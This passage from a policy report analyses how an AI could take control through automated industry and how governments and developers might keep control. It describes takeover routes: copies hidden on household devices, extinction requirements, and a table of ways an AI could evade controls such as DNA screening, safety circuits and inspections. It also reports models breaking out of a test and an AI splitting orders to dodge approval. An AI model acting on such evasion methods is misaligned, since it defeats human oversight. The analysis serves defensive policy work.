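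Cutting the power would work much faster, but people might not be able to bear the consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. The harm from shutting each one down increases roughly in that order. Closing one data centre would mainly hurt its owner and customers, while shutting down electricity and production everywhere could harm billions of people.

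Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for years of growing dependence on AI in which people also lose the skills to manage without it. This could happen faster in some countries than in others. A country with more stored food and more people who could run its farms might still be able to cope with a shutdown when another country no longer could.

A shutdown also has to last. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when restrictions ease. This is speculative, because the AI would run very slowly on such hardware and would need access to a huge number of devices. But if people couldn't be sure they had removed every copy, they might have to keep networks off for months or replace the equipment. A country might not manage without its computers for that long, even if it could for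 a weekend.

### Would an AI destroy itself by removing people?

AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would be a poor way for today's AI to secure its future, because it still needs people. The argument is a response to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second. Without people, the power grid would fail and nobody would replace worn-out chips. Making new chips involves one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few important companies at each step.

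AI Impacts argues that even a very capable AI would be taking a great risk if it planned to work out how to do everything itself, because its whole future would depend on skills it had never tried. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was hiding its aims. It could also keep the necessary experts alive and obedient, but it would have to win over specific people spread across many countries, including any who disliked the idea.

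This is a strong argument against one scenario, where an AI with long-term aims suddenly kills everyone while the world still looks much as it does now. The argument is weaker if the AI has no long-term aims or misjudges its own abilities. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month might also prefer a poor chance of survival to none.

On the day people disappeared, an AI would need only enough power, robots and spare chips to last until it had built the rest of its industry. The argument also assumes that the industry would have to be complete by then. If the AI seized chips that would last six years in normal use and ran a tenth of them at a time, the supply could last up to 60 years, provided the others aged very little in storage. That would be enough time even if learning to make chips took decades, as Lee expects.

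Power would be a more urgent problem. Solar panels can last for decades, but many household systems shut down when the grid does, so somebody would have to rewire them. An AI would need robots that could do this work and repair each other before it could safely do without people. Those robots might come many years before a self-sufficient chip industry, so the period of mutual dependence could end earlier than one would expect from the state of chipmaking.

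*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a slower route, without superintelligence or atomically precise machines. An AI takes over one country through human figureheads, builds a robot industry there, and attacks the rest of the world only when that industry is ready. According to the essay, other countries might still see the build-up and strike first.

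The essay gives a guess of about a year for construction and a forecast that the industry would approach the size of the world economy. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because a country with 5 per cent of the world's industry would need more than four doublings to match the whole, which would take over four years even at Binder's rate of about one doubling a year. The essay also notes that an AI could rule the world without killing anybody, and the argument about self-destruction doesn't exclude that possibility.

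### What RAND found about extinction

The physical scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025, according to The Sociable, and Vermeer summarises it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

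Vermeer's team examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. The world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would cause a catastrophe but probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The team nevertheless judged that a combination of diseases could plausibly cause extinction if the AI also reached the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

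The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of these:

1. an aim that included causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
4. the ability to carry on without people, because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society collapsed

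The fourth is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency but easier to meet. An AI would only have to keep going until it finished, which might take years, and it wouldn't need to grow.

The study is useful evidence that extinction would be difficult to cause, even for an AI that was trying to. But it covers only known threats, not the microscopic machines that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most. The first requirement also looks too strict once an AI controls a growing industry. That industry could make the planet too hot or polluted for people to survive, even if neither the AI nor any person intended to kill them. People would also have lost control long before extinction, since an AI that met only the second and third requirements might already be impossible to stop without greater losses than people would accept.

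### Six months to respond

If a system doubles in size every *d* months and people take *T* months to respond, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) before they finish. Suppose people need six months to notice a dangerous system, agree on what to do and act. In that time, a system that doubles every year grows to about 1.4 times its original size, while one that doubles every two weeks doubles 13 times and grows to about 8,000 times its original size.

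| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | about 4,100 times |
| 2 weeks | about 90 times | about 8,200 times | about 67 million times |

Responding faster helps most when the system is growing quickly. Cutting the response time from six months to three makes little difference if the system doubles in size every year, but if it doubles every two weeks, it will be about 90 times smaller when people act.

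How early people would have to act depends on how fast the system grows and how large it can get before they can no longer stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that they could shut down at most a million robots and that their response would take six months. If the number of robots doubled every year, they would have to start before there were about 700,000. If it doubled every two weeks, they would have to start before there were about 120. Slow growth doesn't guarantee safety, because a system already close to the limit could cross it within months.

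An AI could also start with machines that people had already built. RAND warns policymakers that a hostile AI could need only a software update to take control of millions of robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners, which can't be used to build a factory. A future fleet of a million capable humanoid robots would be much more useful. An AI that had 1,000 of these humanoids and took over a million more would expand its fleet in a day by as much as it otherwise would in ten years of doubling every year.

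Six months is only an example, and detection alone could take longer. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the 2026 break-ins. If a six-month response began after seven months without detection, a system that doubled yearly would be about 2.1 times its starting size by the end of the response.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they first needed to find out who was responsible. Many thought that a rogue AI, if that was the cause, might already have spread too far for any effective response. Factories would be easier to find than software, but the same doubt about who was responsible could delay action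 against a factory that belonged to an apparently normal company.

Officials also lack agreed rules for when to act. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. If governments spent three of the six months arguing over whether the situation was an emergency, a system that doubled every two weeks would grow about 90-fold in that time.

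Ordinary industry would probably run short of resources before it reached the largest numbers in the table. A factory complex that used 10 megawatts of electricity would need about 82 gigawatts after 13 doublings, more than twice Britain's average demand. It would run short of power connections, gears and building sites long before that, and people would probably notice its orders for them. Microscopic replicators would meet such limits much later. A gram of them would grow to only about 8 kilograms after six months of doubling every two weeks, and to about 8 tonnes after another 20 weeks. By the time a shortage of food or energy slowed them down, they might have spread too widely for anyone to remove them.

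### Signs that the threshold is near

In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes three milestones that come before or after full self-sufficiency. They depend on what would happen to an industry if people, or the AI, stopped working in it.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output falls sharply but doesn't stop |
| Parity | Losing the people would reduce output less than losing the AI |
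| Supremacy | Output rises when people leave |

No major physical industry has reached even adequacy, the point at which AI could keep it running without people. If everyone stopped farming, the harvest would fall to nothing despite all the machinery that farmers now use. Chess programs, by contrast, have reached supremacy, because a human partner only makes their play worse.

Cotra applies the milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip plants, their equipment and power stations. Cotra thinks AI research might be close to adequacy, and would not be very surprised if it had already reached it. Parity in research might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Production would reach the milestones later, as AI spread through industry and manufacturers built enough robots. Adequacy in production is close to the minimum for self-sufficient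 AI. Cotra expects that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would depend on automated armed forces, and it would be far too late to start worrying about control.

The point at which AI became adequate to do all the work would be easy to miss, because no company would hand all its work to an AI that could only just manage it. Cotra therefore wants researchers to map everything that keeps AI running and count how many people it still needs. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or frightened people could keep an AI running against everyone else's wishes. The speed of the fall would also show how many years were left.

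Cotra and Lee agree that robots' abilities, prices and production numbers would be useful signs, and Lee would also watch how easy the robots are to repair. Lee would pay special attention to humanoids. Lee thinks people would still be needed if factories kept adding specialised machines with a person beside each one, but large sales of humanoids that could replace a whole worker would change Lee's mind. Cotra would count any automation that removed people from chipmaking or power generation as a sign, because specialised machines could also do much of that work.

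An AI that practised making chips or running its own electricity supply would be a more direct warning. But companies have good commercial reasons to train AI for these jobs, so the practice might look like ordinary progress. Karnofsky also doubts that warning signs would be enough. Signs of trouble appear before many civil wars, yet people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

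Governments could test dependence by measuring how long a data centre and its power supply keep working with nobody on site. They could also run drills to see how long hospitals, farms and water systems keep working with their AI switched off. If the data centre could last a year without people and the nearest city only a week without AI, the people in that city would have very little power left to threaten a shutdown.

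## Which limits on machines and materials would keep production under control?

An AI's industry would still need people if its machines couldn't work without something only people supplied. Engineers have considered building in this dependence since the 1980s, but they were worried about accidents with machines that had no intelligence.

### Runaway replicators

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial bacteria that ate anything could blow around the world like pollen and turn all living things to dust within days. People came to call this danger "grey goo".

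In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000) estimated that the smallest machine able to live off plants and animals would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, one such machine could turn the world's living matter into copies of itself in just over two hours.

Travel time and the supply of sulphur could slow the spread of self-replicating machines. Replicators drifting on the wind would take about a month to cross the world from a single starting point, though releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Drexler's designs contain up to 8 per cent sulphur, compared with 0.2 per cent in the human body, so collecting enough sulphur might make copying up to 41 times slower.

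Heat is harder to avoid. In the designs that Freitas considered most likely, making a kilogram of new machinery releases about 100 megajoules. The world has roughly 5 trillion tonnes of living matter, so converting all of it would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. If the conversion took 20 months, it would add 5 to 6 per cent to the heat that the Earth receives from the Sun and warm the planet by about 4 °C. Faster replicators would make it hotter, and once temperatures passed the boiling point of water, the heat would begin to ruin the living matter they consume. Freitas concluded that people could detect the heat early enough to respond.

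That conclusion depends on the replicators being inefficient. Nobody knows how to build replicators that release a thousandth as much heat, but Drexler thought they might be possible. They could finish in about 14 hours with the same warming.

Another of Freitas's scenarios leaves less time to respond. Airborne replicators that copied themselves using air and sunlight would dim the Sun by 1 per cent after almost two days and block it completely three and a half hours later. Very sensitive dust monitors might give half a day's warning. Freitas proposes storing tiny machines at a million sites, 88 kilograms at each, ready to sweep the air with nets. These machines could not copy themselves, but people would have to build them beforehand, using nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's.

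Freitas thought people were very unlikely to build a free-living replicator by accident while trying to make something else. It would have to move about, protect itself, digest whatever it found, carry its own plans and build copies of itself, all while being smaller than most bacteria.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler (2004) argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that nobody needs to build a machine that can copy itself. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, explains that a factory could instead use many specialised tools, none of which could copy itself. A tool removed from such a factory would stop working, like a light bulb taken out of its socket.

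This argument is a convincing answer to the fear of accidents, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a factory made of fixed tools can still make a second factory. An AI that controlled the factories, their electricity and their raw materials could keep doubling its industry without releasing anything into the wild. A misaligned AI might also have a reason to develop the free-living design that human engineers would avoid, because it needs no supplies from people.

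### Rules for machines that copy themselves

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to write safety rules for the field. The resulting guidelines start from the principle that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can follow this principle in three main ways.

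One limit is to keep the plans out of the machine. Von Neumann's self-copying machine carries its own description on a tape. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an alternative called the broadcast architecture, in which a central computer stores the description and sends out instructions one at a time, for example as pulses of pressure. Large numbers of simple builders carry out each instruction as it arrives and store nothing, much as a cell's ribosomes do. A builder that escaped would stop at once because it would receive no further instructions. Encrypting the broadcast would make it harder for an outsider to send the builders other instructions.

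Freitas and Merkle call this arrangement "inherently safe", particularly when the central computer is large and under people's direct control. If an AI ran that computer, the builders still couldn't escape, but the AI would control them all. People would need to keep something the AI couldn't copy, such as a new code they issued each day, and to understand what they were authorising.

Another way is to make the machine depend on a "vitamin", a fuel or part that does not exist in nature. Biologists have tested this idea on cells. In 2015, Alexis Rovner and colleagues at Yale reported engineering *E. coli* to need an artificial amino acid. When they tried to grow about 100 billion of these cells without it, they found no survivors.

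That is good evidence against escape by random mutation, but an AI could deliberately redesign the cell or learn to make the amino acid. So a vitamin limits an AI only while people make it somewhere the AI doesn't control and keep stocks small. Enough vitamin for 1,000 copies would let a single machine double about ten times.

Designers can also make a machine that works only in a prepared setting, such as a vacuum chamber supplied with purified chemicals. This limit would not hinder current work, because CBN's equipment already needs a vacuum and extreme cold. It would keep replicators out of fields and forests, but an AI in charge of a factory could prepare more chambers.

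The Foresight guidelines also address the risk that self-copying machines could evolve, as engineered cells do. They recommend encrypting a machine's plans so that a single copying error turns the whole plan into nonsense instead of producing a slightly different machine that still works. They also suggest built-in end dates and a record of every copy made. These measures would help against a machine that changed by chance, but an AI that wrote a new design could leave them out.

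No law requires any of these precautions specifically for nanomachines. The 2006 version of the guidelines relied on researchers, companies and governments to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein suggested that later versions might use laboratory certificates, surprise inspections or compulsory insurance. He conceded, however, that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible, which led to the National Research Council's review.

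Freitas and Merkle support the rules but argue that trying to block research on molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups working on defences. In 2000, Freitas proposed a narrower measure that seems better. It would ban building free-living artificial replicators but allow simulations and safer designs. Useful manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators, so the ban would have few drawbacks.

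Umbrello and Baum (2018) point out in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that a technology is easier to govern early, when few careers and institutions depend on it, though people also know less then about what they are governing. They conclude that any research on atomically precise manufacturing should be accompanied by work on how to govern it. CBN's results make that advice more timely than it was in 2018.

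### Checking orders for DNA

Engineered cells need rules sooner than nanomachines do, because the cells already copy themselves. An AI would need DNA to use them, and most laboratories order DNA online. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous germs and toxins, and check who the customer is.

In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders used to be largely voluntary. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that carries penalties and will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides,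 the "letters" of DNA, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole institution.

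The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises other criticisms that biosecurity experts made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that somebody could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy doesn't cover, and to ways of altering DNA that don't require synthesising it. NIST also has a lot of work to do quickly, and its funding for that work isn't guaranteed.

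Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to more of the market, but neither had become law by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to combine them in early 2027 into one law covering every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

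Buyers can get around screening if only some suppliers do it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened, a buyer who tried five suppliers at random would have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that didn't. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

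AI makes the sequence check less reliable. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that some screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can be updated, but it only detects resemblance to sequences listed as harmful, and a protein meant as a part for a molecular machine might not resemble any of them.

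If an AI orders DNA and hires someone to mix it, the customer check and the eight-year record would probably help more than the sequence check. They would force the AI to find a person or company willing to be named on the order, and would give investigators somewhere to start. They wouldn't stop an AI that ran a real biotechnology company. Suppliers bear most of the cost, and careful ones have to compete with rivals that skip these steps, which is one reason large American suppliers support a law that would apply to everyone.

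### Stopping a robot and stopping a factory

Factory robots already have emergency stops that cut the power to their motors through a separate safety circuit, whatever the controlling software commands. Good designs have two channels, either of which can cut the power, so one broken part doesn't disable the stop.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It specifies how reliably safety functions such as the emergency stop must work. These requirements apply to the safety functions rather than the program that plans the robot's movements, so they do little to limit how that program may change itself. The standard is also voluntary unless a law, customer or insurer requires it.

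The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, is more direct. It has special rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which includes behaviour that changes through machine learning:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times.
- The manufacturer must set limits on the safety functions in advance, and the machine must not learn its way past them if that could cause danger.
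- If self-evolving software performs a safety function itself, such as detecting a person in the robot's path, an outside body must assess it before sale.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

These rules suit a robot that might hit a worker, but they have much less to do with what a factory produces. A robot that spends all night assembling other robots is carrying out its defined task inside its defined space, so nobody has a reason to press the stop button.

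A safety circuit can also lose its independence. In 2017, attackers got malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attack was discovered because it accidentally shut down the plant.

An AI could exploit this sort of lapse if it ran the plant, or create one if it designed the plant. Regulators could require a different team to design and test the safety circuit, and could forbid any remote connection to it. They could also require a switch outside the fence that lets the grid operator cut power to the whole site. Separate circuits cost little compared with the robots, but keeping trained people nearby who are willing to use them would cost more. The grid switch would no longer be a safeguard if the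 plant had its own generators.

### Approving plants and tracking parts

Governments could require human approval before anyone builds or expands an automated plant. Planning authorities and electricity companies already approve buildings and grid connections, so they could add a question about control to their existing reviews.

The approval delay would itself slow growth. If automated plants could double in number every year, but each new generation had to wait six months for approval, doubling would take 18 months. After ten years there would be about 100 times as many plants as at the start, instead of about 1,000 times as many. A government that feared a rival would be tempted to grant exemptions to avoid losing that growth.

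A permit should cover robots, machine tools and electricity as well as floor space, because if officials approved only new buildings, an owner could fit twice as many robots into an old one. Officials would also need to limit the total they approve. If they judged each application separately, they could approve 100 plants for good reasons without anyone deciding that the country should have that many.

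Inspectors could then check whether plants matched their permits. If 5 per cent of plants were hiding something, surprise visits to 20 plants chosen at random would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one that was, though inspectors would still have to recognise what was hidden.

Records of key parts would give earlier warning, because a company has to buy parts before it can build robots. Sellers of advanced chips, precision reducers and machine tools could report large orders, much as DNA suppliers report suspicious ones. A government could start cheaply with the parts that only a few firms make. The records would give only a rough count of robots, because some humanoids need twice as many reducers as others. A company that bought 40,000 reducers might have built 1,000 robots or 2,000.

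They would also become less useful as closure rose. A plant that made its own reducers would leave no record of buying them. Governments could respond by tracking the machines that make reducers, and then the machines that make those, but an industry that supplied nearly everything for itself would eventually leave almost no purchases to track. For a while, a company whose purchases fell while its electricity use kept rising would still be a warning sign.

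How an AI could get round each measure depends on its job. The table gives one likely way in each case.

| Measure | If AI designs the machine | If AI runs the plant | If AI advises the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | It hides a memory in the builders | It controls the transmitter | It misdescribes what the instructions build |
| Supplied "vitamin" | It removes the need for it | It stockpiles the vitamin or learns to make it | It understates the stockpile |
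| Prepared setting | It makes the machine hardier | It builds more chambers | It calls the new chambers routine |
| DNA screening | It disguises the sequence | It orders as an ordinary customer | It clears a suspicious order |
| Separate safety circuit | It weakens the circuit | It gives nobody a reason to press stop | It treats real alarms as false ones |
| Approval for new plants | It fits more production into each plant | It expands without applying | It makes every plan look harmless |
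| Records of key parts | It switches to parts that nobody tracks | It makes its own parts | It explains away missing parts |

The last column is the easiest to address. Inspectors could take some measurements without relying on AI-controlled equipment, by installing an electricity meter outside the fence, weighing lorries on a weighbridge and having a person count the robots. These crude figures would limit how far the AI's account could depart from what the plant was doing, though they wouldn't reveal what the AI intended. A second AI adviser from a different developer might also help, unless both had learned the same mistakes or worked together.

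### Failure without a broken part

People could still lose control of a plant that follows all these rules. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a December 2025 study, uses a method from safety engineering to explain how. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break, which works well for machines with fixed behaviour, but an AI can learn and change. A system that contains AI can also become dangerous while every part behaves as its designers intended.

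The method treats any organisation or machine as a set of control loops. A controller gives commands, actuators carry them out, and sensors report what happened, which the controller uses to maintain its own picture of the process. Safety means keeping the process within set limits, and control is lost when the loop no longer enforces them. Analysts first list the harms they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the loops, look for unsafe commands, and work out what might cause a controller to give them. An AI can be the controller in one loop and be controlled in another.

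In a hypothetical factory, an AI plans production and a manager must approve any order above $50,000, but the owner has set no limit on total spending. The AI learns that smaller orders arrive sooner because they don't wait for the manager, so it starts splitting large ones. The purchasing software and the manager both apply the rule correctly, yet after a year the factory has bought the parts for a second production line that nobody approved. The AI need not have been misaligned in any deep sense for this to happen.

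Sensor reports can fail in a similar way. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran before its discovery in 2010, could play back recordings of normal readings while it interfered with the machines, so operators had no reason to step in. Accurate reports can also arrive too late. Robots that doubled every two weeks would more than quadruple between monthly counts, so a limit that looked safe at one count could be far exceeded by the next.

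This kind of analysis would take engineers some time but needs no new technology, and a regulator or insurer could require one before a plant opened. It should catch mistakes like the missing limit on total orders. It is much less clear how well it would work for a whole automated industry. The study covers one simple kind of control loop during normal operation. It does not yet fully address several AI agents acting together, AI that improves itself, controllers that are part human and part AI, or systems with no single controller, and it leaves open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than today's. A network of AI-run plants that built more plants could have all of these features.

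## Which limits on AI developers and their models would matter?

Building permits and safety circuits only help once somebody is building an automated plant. Governments and AI companies could act earlier by limiting the models that would design and run such plants, or the chips those models need. Most proposals from late 2026 take this approach, though they contain little about factories.

### What the companies have promised

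Large AI developers publish policies that name dangerous abilities in advance and describe what the company will do if a model acquires one. Each company chooses its own thresholds for these abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, none of them Chinese.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has reduced the risk enough. At Critical, it must also "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans". In AI research, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 for several months in a row. OpenAI would then halt development until it had worked out what safeguards were needed.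 The second test would trigger that halt late, because three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before the company had to stop.

When a model reaches a threshold, Google DeepMind tightens security and makes a formal argument that the model is safe. The company extended this review beyond public releases to large-scale internal use (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier of "tracked" abilities in April.

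Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy mainly requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. If a model crosses the threshold for AI research, Anthropic therefore mostly has to explain why the risk is acceptable. The biology thresholds have more immediate effects, including filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft.

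The table paraphrases the main thresholds. Google DeepMind's are from its September 2025 version, and the April update merged the risk areas in the first two columns into one.

| Developer | AI research | Loss of control | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | One of four risk areas in its newer governance framework | Helps novices make known weapons (High) or experts make new ones (Critical) |
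| Google DeepMind | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Could evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control | Helps people with modest resources cause mass harm |
| Anthropic | Can replace or greatly speed up large, leading research teams | Has enough access and skill to make serious sabotage plausible | Helps people make known weapons (lower level) or new ones (higher level) |

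None of the three companies has a threshold for an AI that runs factories. Anthropic comes closest on robots, because its research threshold covers other fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power, such as robotics and energy. OpenAI's Critical level for biology also covers a model that could make a dangerous agent from start to finish, using laboratory equipment and no human help. GPT-5 has already directed experiments in Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, though people did much of the work. But OpenAI's threshold applies only to biological and chemical threats, so an AI that used the same equipment to make parts for a molecular machine wouldn't cross it.

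The companies also largely judge for themselves whether a model has reached a danger threshold. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether the models had reached the Critical level for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they hadn't, OpenAI should explain how the threshold works. Another view was that only a more serious weakness, such as one giving deep control of an operating system, would count. If experts can't agree on whether a model reached a threshold even after an incident, the threshold is unlikely to stop a company that is racing its competitors.

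The problem is worse for AI research. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI used outside evaluators for GPT-5.5's biology and hacking skills but not for self-improvement, and that OpenAI's framework doesn't define the safeguards needed at its Critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Google's update an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgement. Companies can also change their own rules quickly. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months.

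### A wait between generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to set some of these rules instead. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could catch up. A follow-up in November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined American legislation. Parekh's *AI* (2026) summarises the proposed rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

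- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed private testers would examine each model and could block its release or its training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the company with an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
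- Developers could not train or use models beyond set levels of ability unless safety and security had kept up.

All of these limits would apply before an AI gained control of production. A tester who blocked a training run would stop the model before it had designed anything. Evaluators inside the company could find out that it was training a model to run chip plants, long before any plant used the model.

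Making each new model wait before it helps to improve its successor is meant to limit the feedback loop in AI software. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of feedback a year, however fast the research became. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait 26.

Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between this wait and the one Amodei recommends to commercial pressure. Amodei says the wait may get longer. Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model, the stage where a model learns to predict text, from November to January at the earliest. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. A company can evidently slow down a little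 without a law, but a 14-day wait would hardly affect a developer that takes months to produce each generation of models.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations would follow once self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days each time would add 12 weeks in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would add 12 to 18 months, which is long enough for several thorough reviews, though not for most new laws.

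Even the longer wait has loopholes. A developer could train a series of slightly better models, each too similar to the last to count as "significantly more capable". The older model could also continue the research during the wait.

### A limit on how capable AI may become

OpenAI published a different plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's outline. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit.

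OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing such limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a passage and record, at each point, the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word one chance in eight every time would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

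Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to limits on computing power because AI research has sped up partly by using chips more efficiently. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though this helps competitors, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's.

But Kaplan doubts that perplexity can support a limit by itself. Kaplan argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable, because researchers measure it before reinforcement learning. Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection matters especially for factories, because controlling a robot or a production line is the kind of skill that a model learns by trying things and getting feedback. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore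 differ in whether they can run a plant.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, calls the plan a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is fair if OpenAI decides when its own safeguards are good enough. If someone else decided, even a limit that moved could hold a model back for years.

OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed human ability also addresses only part of the danger from manufacturing. It could keep an AI from becoming clever enough to design a nanofactory, if one is possible, but it would not restrict how much a human-level AI may control. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario were no smarter than people, and running a robot industry might not require superintelligence.

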